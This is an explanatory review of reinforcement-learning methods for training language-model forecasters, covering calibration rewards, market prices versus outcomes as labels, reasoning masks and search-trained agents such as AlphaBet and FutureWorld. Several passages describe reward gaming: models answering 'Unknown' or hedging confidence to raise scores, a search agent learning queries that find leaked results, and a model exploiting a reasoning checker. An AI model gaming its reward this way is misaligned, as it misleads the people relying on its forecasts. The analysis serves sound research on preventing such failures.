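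Chandak and colleagues compared three rewards on 207 validation questions from *The Guardian*. The first rewarded accuracy alone and led to overconfident models that scored worse than a model that always stated zero confidence. Another was RLCR's reward, which they call the Brier score alone because it equals a Brier score for open-ended answers plus a constant. Unlike the reward that led to empty answers in Damani and colleagues' experiment, it includes the point for correctness. Training with it improved both accuracy and calibration, but the trained model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of the questions.

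The theorem still holds here, since any honest guess has an expected reward of $p^2$ and "Unknown" earns nothing. But for a guess with a 5% chance, $p^2$ is only 0.0025. The expected reward for an answer with stated confidence $q$ can also be written as

$$E[R] = q(2p-q)$$

which is negative whenever the model states more than twice the true chance. If it gives that 5% guess a confidence of 15%, it loses 0.0075 on average and would have done better to say "Unknown". A model that is still learning to judge long shots will make this mistake often.

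The reward also does little to reinforce right answers given with low confidence. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one, or 0.10 at 5%. So when one rollout in eight gives the right name for a hard question, but with low confidence, the update hardly makes that answer more likely.

To address this, the team added a second point for a correct answer. The gap between right and wrong at 5% confidence grows from 0.10 to 1.10, and the average reward for the badly judged guess above is now 0.0425 instead of negative. The model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its true confidence, because the new reward is the general one with $\lambda = 2$. The model trained this way said "Unknown" about 4% of the time. It was more accurate than the model trained on RLCR's reward, with about the same Brier score. This would be expected if the extra correct answers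 were mostly long shots, which add little to the score even when the model judges them well.

A bigger bonus, though, makes up more of the difference in reward between rollouts, so calibration has less influence on each update. Chandak and colleagues tried only these three rewards, and the best weight for the bonus may depend on how hard the questions are.

### May to August 2025

The final run used GRPO without standard-deviation normalization, with eight rollouts per question and up to five news passages in each prompt. It went through the questions five times, although the Polymarket team had warned against repeating forecasting questions. That team had also trained in date order, but Chandak and colleagues saw no notable difference between date order and random order.

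The test questions came from five other outlets: Al Jazeera, *Time*, *The Independent*, Fox News and NDTV. All the questions resolved after April 2025, when Alibaba released the Qwen3 weights, so the original model can't have known the answers. The team started with 1,000 questions and discarded any that Grok couldn't answer with a search tool or that had resolved too early. They then removed ambiguous, trivial or very local questions by hand, which left 302.

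OpenForecaster answered 33% of the 302 questions correctly. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is about fifteen times its size, and was more accurate than Qwen3-235B, though a little less accurate than some of the other large models. With this many questions, the margin of error on its accuracy is about plus or minus five percentage points, so small differences in the ranking mean little. Accuracy and Brier scores both worsened from May to August, as expected if events further from the training data are harder to predict.

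On FutureX, an outside benchmark, OpenForecaster had the highest accuracy by a wide margin, but the test covered only 86 questions. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it beat DeepSeek-R1 but was well behind GPT-OSS-120B. Adding retrieved news passages raised the accuracy of every model the team tried, by 9% to 18%.

### Better answers or better hedging

OpenForecaster's score could have risen without any improvement in its answers, because a wrong answer scores higher when the model's confidence in it is lower. One validation question was which country would face a new 25% American tariff by July 30, 2025. The correct answer was India. The original model answered South Korea with 85% confidence and scored −0.72. After 400 training steps, it gave the same answer with 60% confidence and scored −0.36. Later, it answered China with 30% confidence and scored −0.09.

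The average score under RLCR's reward can be split to separate such cases. Sort the answers into groups by stated confidence $q$, and let $h$ be the share of right answers in each group. If $a$ is the overall accuracy, the average reward is

$$a^2+\text{Var}(h)-\text{mean}\left[(q-h)^2\right]$$

The variance of $h$ measures discrimination, and is large when high-confidence answers are right much more often than low-confidence ones. The last term is miscalibration. A model that is right a third of the time and always gives a confidence of 33% scores 0.11. If it instead gave 60% for half the questions and 6% for the other half, and was right at those rates, it would score 0.18 with the same accuracy.

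For one variant, the team first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate Grok-3-Mini's reasoning on 10,000 questions, then gave it the same reinforcement learning as OpenForecaster. This model was more accurate and much better calibrated than OpenForecaster but had a slightly lower Brier score. By the formula, it must have been worse at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones.

OpenForecaster's answers also improved. Overall accuracy on the validation questions, calculated from the team's breakdown by question type, rose from about 36% before training to 43% after. Accuracy on world news rose most, from 22% to 33%, though on only 20 questions, and accuracy on sport didn't improve. Since hedging can't raise accuracy, the model must have learned something about choosing answers. But the gain includes the Harvard question and every question where the model learned to offer a guess. It is hard to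 say how much of the rest comes from a better understanding of events. A useful test would be to rewrite the same questions with less background and see whether the gain remains.

### What carries over to other tasks

After training, OpenForecaster was also better calibrated on SimpleQA's short factual questions and on two exam-style benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, none of which involve predicting the future. A developer could use the model's stated confidence to reduce false answers, for example by replacing any answer below 10% confidence with "I don't know".

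Forecasting questions may not be what improved calibration on other tests. RLCR's training on HotpotQA involved no future events, and it also improved calibration on tests it hadn't trained for. A reward for honest confidence is the more likely cause in both cases. Testing whether forecasting questions add anything would require training two copies of one model with the same reward, one on news and one on trivia, and comparing them on a third subject. In the RLCR experiment, the improvement on other benchmarks was mostly in the model's ability to tell when it was likely to be wrong. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.68, while average accuracy rose by only about two points over the correctness-only model.

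Chandak and colleagues also tested whether the model's long-range forecasts were consistent with each other. They used ten checks that Daniel Paleka and others had devised for questions about events up to 2028. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%, and two events together can't be more likely than either alone. One measure of inconsistency is based on the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from the contradictions, and the other compares the contradictions with the errors expected from random noise.

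The paper's main text reports improvements of 44% and 19% on these measures, but its detailed results show only 15% and 4%. Forecasts about pairs of events became much more consistent, with violations down by 75% on the betting measure. But violations rose by 46% on the simplest check, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Perhaps training on questions that take the event for granted doesn't prepare the model well to consider its opposite.

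Consistency is only indirect evidence of forecasting skill. According to Chandak and colleagues, the two correlate strongly, but a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the check on opposites perfectly.

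## One noisy outcome or an estimated probability as the target

OpenForecaster and the Polymarket forecaster both learned from the actual outcomes of events. A trainer who has an estimate of an event's probability, such as a betting price, could score forecasts against that estimate instead. The choice matters because a single outcome gives very little information about the event's probability.

### How many outcomes it takes

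Take again a 70% event and forecasts of 60% and 90%. By Brier score, the 60% forecast loses by 0.15 when the event happens and wins by 0.45 when it doesn't. The average advantage of the 60% forecast, and the standard deviation of that advantage from one event to the next, are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{mean} &= 0.3(0.45) - 0.7(0.15) = 0.03\\
\text{standard deviation} &= (0.45+0.15)\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.275
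\end{aligned}
$$

The average advantage over $n$ independent events has a standard error of $0.275/\sqrt{n}$. The expected gap of 0.03 equals two standard errors when $n = (2 \times 0.275/0.03)^2$, or about 340 outcomes.

For any two forecasts with midpoint $m$, the same calculation gives

$$n = \frac{4p(1-p)}{(m-p)^2}$$

because the comparison depends only on whether such events happen more or less often than $m$, which is 75% in the example. Gross errors show up quickly and small ones very slowly.

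| Forecasts for a 70% event | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 21 |
| 60% and 90% | 336 |
| 70% and 80% | 336 |
| 70% and 74% | 2,100 |

If the trainer could score forecasts against the true probability of 70%, a single comparison would show that the 60% forecast is better than the 90% forecast, with a loss of 0.01 rather than 0.04. A rough estimate of the probability would also work, since the 60% forecast has the lower loss for any target below 75%. Because the Brier score is proper, scoring against outcomes also gives the 60% forecast a lower average loss, but only over many events.

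Sampling more rollouts doesn't reduce this noise, because all the rollouts on a question share its outcome. The noise averages out only across questions that have something in common. Single outcomes were enough in the simulation from the gene study because each category had about 500 questions. News events are much less repetitive. Ten thousand news questions may be plenty to correct general overconfidence, but only a few dozen of them might be about central banks.

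### Coin flips in place of answers

In his October 2025 Oxford thesis, Levy tested how this noise affects a language model. He needed questions with known probabilities, so he made them from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, keeping those with answers between 25 and 75. He trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, in three ways. In regular training, the reward depended on the squared distance from the true answer. In randomized training, Levy treated the answer as the percentage chance that the label would be 100 rather than 0, so a problem with the answer 40 had a 40% chance of getting the label 100. In format-only training, the reward depended only on whether the model formatted its answer correctly.

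In Levy's first two randomized runs, which differed in their coin flips, one model ended up close to regular training and the other close to format-only training. He therefore repeated the experiment with more random seeds. After 512 examples, the randomized models got about 65% of the problems exactly right, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between runs. Regular training reached about 75% and format-only training about 67.5%.

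Levy concludes that noisy labels are usually harmful. The ten-point gap between training on coin flips and regular training is four standard deviations, which is hard to dispute. The gap to format-only training is only one standard deviation, and the format-only figure comes from a single run. The evidence that the coin flips didn't help is therefore stronger than the evidence that they hurt.

The test is also stricter than forecasting. It counts 62 as wrong when the right answer is 60, whereas a forecaster loses almost nothing by saying 62% for a 60% event. By the formula above, it would take 9,600 coin flips to tell 60 from 62, but only 43 to tell 60 from a large error like 30.

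Levy also used ordinary GRPO, with standard-deviation normalization. In his October 2026 note, he regrets this too and says it weakens his results for training on outcomes. When the right answer is 60% and the model's answers cluster around it, the formula for GRPO's moving target gives odds of $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$, or 69%. The randomized runs may therefore have pushed the model away from answers it already had right. Regular training doesn't have this problem because its answers are fixed.

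An earlier experiment with real outcomes went worse. Levy trained models on resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, another forecasting site, and let them read Wikipedia articles as they stood before the forecast date. The models consistently ended up forecasting 50% for every question. Levy attributes this to the noise of training on outcomes at such a small scale. Normalization is a less obvious explanation, since it usually drives forecasts towards 0% and 100%. But a model that always forecasts 50% can't easily recover, because when every rollout gives the same forecast, they all get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and GRPO gets no training signal from the outcome.

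### Training on Polymarket prices

For his main experiment, Levy used market prices as a substitute for the unknown probabilities. He took the 512 yes-or-no markets with the highest trading volume on Polymarket and had a search model from the company Perplexity summarize the news for each. With $m$ for the price and $q$ for the forecast, the reward was

$$m\ln q + (1-m)\ln(1-q)$$

This is the log score a forecast would earn on average if events happened as often as the prices imply. Levy trained two copies each of three small models for one pass and tested them on the last 128 questions of that pass. In the table, scores closer to zero are better.

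| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (no added training) | −0.62 | |

The small models overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model from Anthropic. But Claude did only slightly better than answering 50% every time, which scores −0.69 whatever the prices are, and the small models had started out much worse than that. Part of their gain may have come from learning the typical price. If the average price were 10%, a model that always answered 10% would score −0.33, about as well as the trained models. The scores also measure agreement with traders, which isn't quite the same as accuracy about events.

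All three sizes reached about the same level, and Levy infers that the summaries were limiting them. One summary wrongly stated that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had broken down in the way the market's rules required. The model answered 100%, while the market stood at 0.6%. When Levy provided longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the small models.

Using prices as labels creates a new kind of leakage, because a news summary can contain the price. Levy later found the exact price or something close to it in eight of his 1,024 summaries. He calculates that these leaks could have changed the gap between any two models by at most 0.039, too little to reverse the result.

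### Less noise, but errors that don't average out

Xu and colleagues describe the choice between outcomes and market prices as a tradeoff between variance and bias. Prices vary much less than outcomes, but traders can be wrong in the same direction about many similar events. Lee and colleagues recommend prices when the training set has few similar questions and outcomes when it has many.

A small calculation shows where the balance might lie. Suppose prices for a certain kind of event are too high by $b$ on average, with an additional random error of standard deviation $s$. If a model effectively averages its labels over $N$ such events, the expected squared errors are

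$$\text{outcomes: } \frac{p(1-p)}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{prices: } b^2 + \frac{s^2}{N}$$

For events with a 70% probability, if prices have a bias of 5 percentage points and a random error of 10 points, prices and outcomes are equally good labels at 80 events. With fewer events, prices are better. If the bias is only 2 points, prices are better up to 500 events.

Random noise in the prices can't by itself explain the eventual advantage of outcomes, although Lee and colleagues attribute it to noise. Among quantities between 0 and 1 that average 70%, one that is always either 0 or 1 has the largest variance. Unbiased prices would therefore be at least as good as outcomes at any $N$. Outcomes can do better at large $N$ only if the errors in prices are systematic and so don't average out.

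It is uncertain whether Polymarket prices have such a bias. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a paper mainly about misleading comparisons between machine-learning tools, checks 160 markets priced at up to 55 cents. The prices implied that 60 of the events would happen, and 50 did. The prices were about 6 percentage points too high on average, but by a rough calculation this gap is less than two standard errors, so chance could explain it.

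A model trained only on prices earns the most reward by using its evidence to predict what traders would pay. If that evidence includes something traders have missed, using it lowers the model's reward. The model could still be more accurate than individual prices by averaging away their random errors, particularly in thin markets, but it would keep any errors the prices share.

Lee and colleagues therefore suggest using prices together with outcomes, and giving the price less weight when a market has few participants. If the reward uses squared errors, with weight $w$ on the price and $1-w$ on the outcome, the forecast with the highest expected reward is $wm+(1-w)p$, where $m$ is the market price and $p$ is the true probability. At equal weights, a price that is 6 points too high raises this forecast by 3 points, and the noise from the outcome is half as large as when the reward uses the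 outcome alone.

They also propose taking the price from a later date, between the forecast and the resolution. In their SpaceX example, news of a test arrives in February, between the question in December and the flight in March. Suppose the test has a 60% chance of success, and the flight then has a 90% chance if the test succeeds and a 30% chance if it fails. In December, the flight's chance of success is

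$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.66$$

If traders judge correctly, the February price will be 90 or 30 cents. It still averages 66 cents, but its variance is 0.086, compared with 0.224 for the final outcome. A trainer can also use the February price before the question resolves. But any bias among February's traders goes into the label.

Levy has since moved away from prices. He found that training on high-volume markets quickly improved the model on similar questions but generalized poorly to others. He thinks this is because heavily traded questions attract a lot of published commentary, so the model learns to look for other people's forecasts instead of making its own, which fails on questions few people have written about. He went back to real resolutions, this time with a model that gathers its own evidence. Because he changed both the tools and the labels, his experience doesn't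 isolate the effect of the labels.

### Win rates in American football

Sport offers a way to estimate probabilities without using a market. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate the chance that the team with the ball would win, at any point in a National Football League game. They used the betting market only for comparison.

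Scoring each forecast against the final result made the model's calibration worse. Singh and colleagues partly attribute this to the noise in a single result. The problem is worse than it looks in football data because every play in a game shares the same final result. A set of 340 plays might cover only two or three games, and therefore only two or three independent outcomes.

Singh and colleagues replaced the game's result as the target with the share of past teams that won from a similar position. Suppose teams leading by four points in the third quarter, with the ball at midfield, had won 640 of 1,000 earlier games (invented figures). The target would be 64%, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A single result is either 0% or 100%, and has a standard deviation of 48 percentage points around the same average.

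It is hard to decide which positions count as similar. A narrow definition might leave only 25 games and a standard error of almost 10 percentage points. Xu and colleagues mention this noise as a limit of the method. A broad definition gives more games but mixes strong positions with weaker ones. Either way, the win rate leaves out anything the definition ignores, such as an injury to the quarterback on the previous play.

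With this reward, the model became as well calibrated as the betting market, and better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model that had no training on the task. The trained model, the general-purpose model and a simple statistical table all had the same Brier score, and the market's was slightly better. Singh and colleagues conclude that the market's lead came from live information about the game that the other three lacked. If so, better use of the same inputs would not have closed the gap.

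### Keeping the reward away from the reasoning

The other problem in the football study was that training on the final probability made the model's written reasoning incoherent. The Polymarket forecaster's garbled text may have had the same cause. Xu and colleagues warn that if a team wins, training reinforces the rollouts in which the model argued for a win, whether or not the evidence at the time supported that argument. The model may then learn to write rationales for results instead of weighing evidence.

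Singh and colleagues prevented the corruption with a gradient mask. For a rollout made up of words $x_1, \dots, x_T$ with advantage $A$, a simplified form of the update is

$$A\sum_{t=1}^{T} k_t\,\nabla \log \pi(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to each word and $\nabla$ is the direction of change in the weights that raises it. In ordinary training, $k_t$ is 1 for every word. The mask sets it to 0 for the reasoning and leaves it at 1 for the final forecast. The model still writes its reasoning and reads it before answering, but the reward acts directly only on the answer. If the model tends to say 80% after a certain kind of argument, and 65% would score better, it learns to give a lower number after that argument. It gets no direct push to argue differently.

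The protection is only partial, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a change meant for one can affect the other. In the football experiments, though, the masked model's reasoning stayed intact and its forecasts followed from it. Singh and colleagues also had the model forecast without any reasoning, and this was the version that matched the market's calibration.

These results weaken one argument for the claim that models learn to reason from outcomes. A model can become well calibrated without writing any reasoning. Better calibration after training may therefore mean only that the model has learned which number to give, so it isn't in itself evidence of better reasoning.

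Football, however, is an easy case for forecasting without reasoning, because a statistical table based on the score, the clock and the position of the ball does as well as the language model. No such table exists for a question about a new trade dispute. Training also improved OpenForecaster's answers, not just its stated confidence. One way to measure how much reasoning contributes would be to train two copies of a model on the same news questions, one with the mask and one without, and compare their discrimination.

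*Trade-R1* (2026), a paper on training models to trade in financial markets, takes the opposite approach and checks the reasoning. It treats the return on a trade as the value justified by the reasoning plus random market noise. When the noise is large, the optimizer can't distinguish sound reasoning from luck. The proposed reward therefore depends on both the return and whether the reasoning is valid.

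Applying the idea to forecasts would need some care because the negative Brier score is never above zero. Multiplying it by a validity score between 0 and 1 would shrink the penalty most when the reasoning is worst, which would encourage bad reasoning. The model could also learn to exploit the checker.

### Why some researchers stay with outcomes

Several successful forecasters in the literature learned only from single outcomes. In the published version of *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, GRPO without the division lowered the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.192 when trained on the full set of questions. In *Do Your Own Research*, training on prediction-market outcomes made a 35-billion-parameter model more accurate and reduced its calibration error by 31%. Levy's arithmetic test used 512 examples and kept the division, so it is weak evidence about what models can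 learn from outcomes at the scale of these papers.

Turtel and colleagues emphasize the supply of outcome labels. Every question that resolves gets a label without human annotation, whereas a market price exists only if people have set up a market and traded in it. The generated questions that improved their 32-billion-parameter model had no corresponding market. Football-style win rates are even scarcer than market prices because they require hundreds of comparable situations with known results.

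Levy now also considers the noise manageable. He compares it to the first stage of training a language model, in which the model predicts a probability for every possible next word but is scored only against the word the writer used. Sometimes that word is a typing error, and an excellent prediction gets a poor score. Developers handle this by lowering the learning rate as training goes on, so that the random parts of many small updates cancel out. The comparison is encouraging, but that stage uses trillions of words, while the largest forecasting run described here used 110,000 questions.

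## Training the search for evidence as well as the forecast

In most experiments so far, a separate program collected the articles, and the reward trained the model only to read them and make a forecast. The model couldn't use any news that the program missed. Levy found that such training stops helping at a level set by the stored news summary, and concluded that the model has to learn to find its own evidence. Ye and colleagues trained a research agent called AlphaBet to do this, and *FutureWorld* did the same with live questions. The forecasting company Mantic has left search out of its training, which makes it a useful comparison.

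| System | Evidence during training | Does the reward train the search? | When the trainer learns the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantic | Stored research summaries | No | Before training |
| Levy | A reconstructed past internet | Yes | Before training |
| AlphaBet | A dated news archive | Yes | Before training |
| FutureWorld | Live web search | Yes | A day after the forecast |

### Research done in advance

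In Mantic's system, search agents research a question and write up what they find, and then another model reads the write-up and makes a forecast. For a question about whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, the agents would look for military movements in the Caribbean, statements by President Trump and news of Venezuela's economy. Mantic's post for Thinking Machines describes training the forecasting model, GPT-OSS-120B, on about 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date. Mantic did the research once per question and stored it, so the model read the same text in every rollout.

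The model doesn't state a probability directly. It describes when the event might next happen, as a weighted mixture of scenarios, and the chance of its happening before the deadline follows from that. For an imaginary ceasefire, the model might give 30% weight to talks that are close to a deal, with an average wait of 60 days, and 70% to a deadlock, with an average wait of 600 days. If both waits follow an exponential distribution, the chance of a ceasefire within $t$ days is

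$$F(t) = 0.3\,(1-e^{-t/60}) + 0.7\,(1-e^{-t/600})$$

which comes to 15% for 30 days and 33% for 90 days. With this method a later deadline can never get a lower probability than an earlier one.

Mantic scores only the forecast probability that an event happens by the deadline, so a ceasefire on day 5 and one on day 85 count the same. Levy suggests training models to predict the date itself. In a large group of rollouts on a yes-or-no question, a small model will usually produce one forecast of 0% and another of 100%, one of which always gets a perfect score. A wild guess at a date is much less likely to be right.

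For testing, Mantic used questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025 and Metaculus's baseline score. This is the log score rescaled so that certainty in the right answer earns 100 and a forecast of 50% earns 0:

$$100\,(1+\log_2 q)$$

where $q$ is the probability given to what happened. Forecasting 18.8% every time, the share of similar questions that had resolved "yes" in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. Training raised GPT-OSS-120B from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. In terms of probability, the model's typical forecast for the actual outcome (the geometric mean) went from 65% to 69%. Further training didn't help, which fits the plateau Levy describes.

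Without the stored research and the mixture tools, training added only about 3 points, and the model never matched the untrained version that had both. Mantic removed them together, so it is unclear how much the research alone contributed.

The dates in this experiment raise a concern about leakage. The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, and the test questions fall in the middle of that period. Mantic describes the test questions as unseen, but research written for a training question in October could easily mention how something turned out in May. The post doesn't say whether the training and test data were separated by date, or how the search agents avoided articles published after the forecast date. If either kind of leakage occurred, the trained model had an advantage over the general models, whose knowledge ended before the tournament began.

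Mantic also looked for the best combination of five forecasts from different models. It consisted of two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. What counts in a combination is whether the models make different mistakes. If two forecasters' errors have the same average square $v$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the error of their average is

$$\frac{v\,(1+\rho)}{2}$$

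so a second opinion removes 25% of the error at a correlation of 0.5 but only 5% at 0.9. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar predictions and gained little from each other. Removing Grok 4 hurt the combination most, and removing the trained model came second. Mantic seems to have chosen the weights on the same questions it used for scoring, which flatters any combination. Still, training on outcomes apparently gave the model a somewhat different view of events from the commercial models', and that has value even if its accuracy is no better.

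### An internet that stops at the forecast date

To train the search, a developer has to let the model look for news about an event as if the event hadn't happened yet. Levy built a copy of the internet for this purpose and limited each tool differently.

| Tool | What the model can do | How Levy limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Look for articles and background | Searches old copies and past revisions of Wikipedia, and the news archive AskNews |
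| Page fetching | Open a web address | Goes through the Wayback Machine, which stores pages as they stood on past dates |
| Data services | Look up share prices or Google search trends | Cuts off the data at the forecast date |

The model isn't told that the page-fetching tool uses an archive, and Levy has seen no sign that it has detected that it is working in the past. Stored copies are safer than a live search engine with a date limit, which can return pages edited after that date. Later information can still get in, because official statistics can be revised after they are first published, and a data service may supply the revised figure under the old date.

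Leakage is more dangerous when the reward also trains the search, because a model that writes its own queries can learn which ones find leaks, while a model given a fixed summary can exploit only the leaks in that summary. If one rollout in eight finds a page that reveals the result, that rollout will probably get the best score, and training will make its queries more common. The model would then score better and better in the simulated past but fail on real questions.

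Levy also found that training compute grows with the square of a rollout's length, but that a model trained with as few as three tool calls could make good use of ten when tested. If length is proportional to the number of calls, training with three takes about an eleventh as much compute as training with ten.

With these tools, Levy trained DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model than those in his thesis. He reports that the trained model clearly beat much bigger commercial models on 100 questions from Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for AI systems, and that it was still improving when he stopped training. Nearly all the training questions had resolved before the test questions opened.

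A hundred questions is a small test. If the gap between two models' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, which is plausible, the average gap over 100 questions has a standard error of 0.02, so only differences of about 0.04 or more stand out from chance. Training improved the Polymarket forecaster's score by 0.025, which is less than that. Levy also used the same test for successive versions while he changed the tools and the training data, so a version can look best partly by luck.

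He tried one version in live Metaculus competitions in March 2026, and it won a few hundred dollars. This is modest evidence, but it rules out the worst case, in which the model had learned only to exploit the simulation. A version with ordinary live tools did better than one restricted to the dated tools, so access to more of the web mattered more than the model's familiarity with its training environment.

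### One event, several forecasts

Ye and colleagues trained AlphaBet, an agent based on GLM-4.5-Air, on 1,028 Polymarket events. It forecast each event on several dates, for 3,965 forecasts in total. On each date, it could search a news archive, open articles and run short programs before giving a probability for every possible answer.

The search tool returns only articles dated on or before the forecast date, and the agent can open only articles that its own searches found. The date filter can fail because an article's date usually comes from the page itself. If a newspaper updates a story without changing the date, the archive may contain news from after the forecast.

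An early forecast and a late one can be judged by the same outcome, even though the right probability changes as news comes in. In the SpaceX example, a proper scoring rule gives the December forecaster the best average reward for saying 66%, because 66% of flights that look like this one in December succeed. The February forecaster does best by saying 90% or 30%, depending on how the test went.

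The four or so forecasts for each event share one result, so the training set contains at most 1,028 independent outcomes.

A forecaster can go wrong by missing evidence or by misjudging the evidence it found, and Ye and colleagues prove that the two errors add up neatly. For a yes-or-no event, let $q$ be the probability implied by everything in the archive at that date, $q_H$ the probability implied by what the agent read, and $p$ the agent's forecast. With the Brier score, the average loss beyond the best possible forecaster's is

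$$E[(q-p)^2] = \underbrace{E[(q-q_H)^2]}_{\text{information gap}} + \underbrace{E[(q_H-p)^2]}_{\text{reporting gap}}$$

Expanding the square on the left also gives a cross term, $2E[(q-q_H)(q_H-p)]$, which is zero. Across the cases that look the same to the agent, $q_H$ is the average of $q$, so the differences $q-q_H$ cancel out.

For example, the archive might contain an article that shows whether a merger has a 90% or a 10% chance of going through, when both were equally likely beforehand. An agent that misses the article should say 50%. If it says 70%, the information gap is 0.16 and the reporting gap is 0.04. Teaching it to report honestly would remove only the reporting gap, which is a fifth of the total.

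The proof holds only if the agent reads nothing containing information from after the forecast date. It also doesn't guarantee that training reduces both gaps, because reducing either one can raise the reward.

### Better searching or better reading

Ye and colleagues tested AlphaBet on 797 forecasts from Forecast-Dojo, which also supplied its training events, and on 343 questions from FutureX. All the test events date from March to May 2026. The Brier scores below run from 0 to 2, as in the team's experiments on normalization. The team trained AlphaBet without dividing by the standard deviation.

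| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy | Forecast-Dojo: Brier | FutureX: accuracy | FutureX: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Untrained, with the BLF method | 45.8% | 0.671 | 51.1% | 0.592 |
| Trained with OpenForecaster's recipe | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several dates | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
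| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

AlphaBet came close to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model from Anthropic that used the same tools. But more than half of the gain on Forecast-Dojo was possible without training. In a procedure called BLF, the untrained model updates a written record of its beliefs after each search, and the final forecast averages four attempts. BLF lowered the Brier score on Forecast-Dojo from 0.731 to 0.671 but helped much less on FutureX.

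OpenForecaster's recipe trains a model on fixed news passages. When Ye and colleagues gave the resulting model search tools, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. They think it did poorly because it gathered too little evidence. The scoring may also have hurt it. OpenForecaster gives one answer with a confidence, and Ye and colleagues split the remaining probability evenly among the other options, which averaged about seven, so the model had no way to express a close race between two candidates.

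To separate the effect of searching from that of reading, the researchers saved the articles that the untrained model and AlphaBet had found and gave each set to models with no search tools. They also had the models forecast without any articles.

| Model that reads and forecasts | Untrained model's articles | AlphaBet's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
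| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Every model that forecast from AlphaBet's articles did better with them, including two from other companies, so the agent had learned to find evidence that other models could use. But the improvement was only 0.011 to 0.016. With the articles held fixed, replacing the untrained model with AlphaBet as the forecaster improved the score by about 0.06, roughly four times as much. AlphaBet still scored 0.035 better than the untrained model with no articles to read, so it had also learned better starting estimates or more cautious probabilities.

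These results suggest that having evidence matters a great deal and that training the search matters less. Even articles found by the untrained model improved AlphaBet's score by 0.123 compared with having none, so the untrained model was evidently a decent searcher.

The untrained model also scored 0.702 when it read its own saved articles and 0.731 when it had to search and forecast in one go, while AlphaBet's two scores are almost identical. So perhaps a quarter of AlphaBet's total gain came from handling long sequences of searches better, or from giving fewer unusable answers after them. In these experiments, training the search as well as the forecast may have helped as much by teaching the model to use its tools as by improving its choice of articles.

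Forecasting each event on several dates also helped. AlphaBet beat the version with one date per event by 0.072 when the event was more than two weeks away and by 0.017 in the last three days. Both versions had the same number of rollouts per update, but AlphaBet saw nearly four times as many different training prompts, so some of its advantage may come from that variety. Training on 3,965 separate events with one date each would control for this, if enough suitable events exist.

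### Which action earned the reward

When an agent takes dozens of steps before it gets a score, the trainer has to decide which steps deserve the credit. As usual with GRPO, everything AlphaBet writes on a given date gets the same advantage, including its search queries. The text of the articles is excluded because the model didn't write it. If a rollout finds the decisive article and then misreads it, the low score discourages the query as well as the misreading. Comparing 16 rollouts on each question averages out some of this error, but a query affects the score only through the forecast that follows, which may be one reason the search improved so little.

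The problem is worse when the benefit comes later. Ye and colleagues also trained a version of AlphaBet that keeps a notebook from one forecast date to the next. It did slightly worse than the version that started fresh on each date, with a Brier score of 0.630 on Forecast-Dojo and 0.545 on FutureX. They suspect this is because each date has its own reward. A note in March saying that a court will rule on May 12 could greatly improve the forecast in May, but training rewards the note based only on the March forecast's score.

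A simple remedy would be to also reward each note with the sum of all later scores. But those scores all depend on one outcome, so adding four of them can nearly quadruple the noise, whereas adding four scores from independent outcomes would only double it. Ye and colleagues leave the problem for future work.

### Waiting for the answer

The surest way to prevent leakage is to train on events that haven't happened yet. Every evening at eight, the FutureWorld system collects questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F. It gets about 2,000 usable questions a day from 72 websites and keeps 500 after balancing the subjects. An agent searches the live web and makes four forecasts for each question. The system stores the complete rollouts, looks up the outcomes the following evening, and only then computes the rewards and updates the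 model.

The team trained three small agents, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters, in this way on two graphics processors. After eight days, accuracy, Brier score and calibration had generally improved. The team gave the copies saved on each day the same test on the same evening, so easier questions on some days can't explain the trend.

The improvement may have a simpler explanation than better research. When a daily question is whether a temperature will fall in a narrow band, the answer is usually no, and a model that learns this will improve on all three measures. The improvement covered most subjects, but expecting a no could help with many of them. The team's other test is more convincing. For five days, the agents answered multiple-choice and numerical questions as well as yes-or-no ones, and all of them did better than before training. Some beat GPT-5.4 with web search on some days.

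*FutureWorld* discards questions that had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time, which were 35.65% of the total on average. That leaves about 320 questions a day, or roughly 2,600 over the eight days. The discarded questions include events that were late, postponed or cancelled, so a model trained on the rest gets little practice at judging whether a scheduled event will go ahead.

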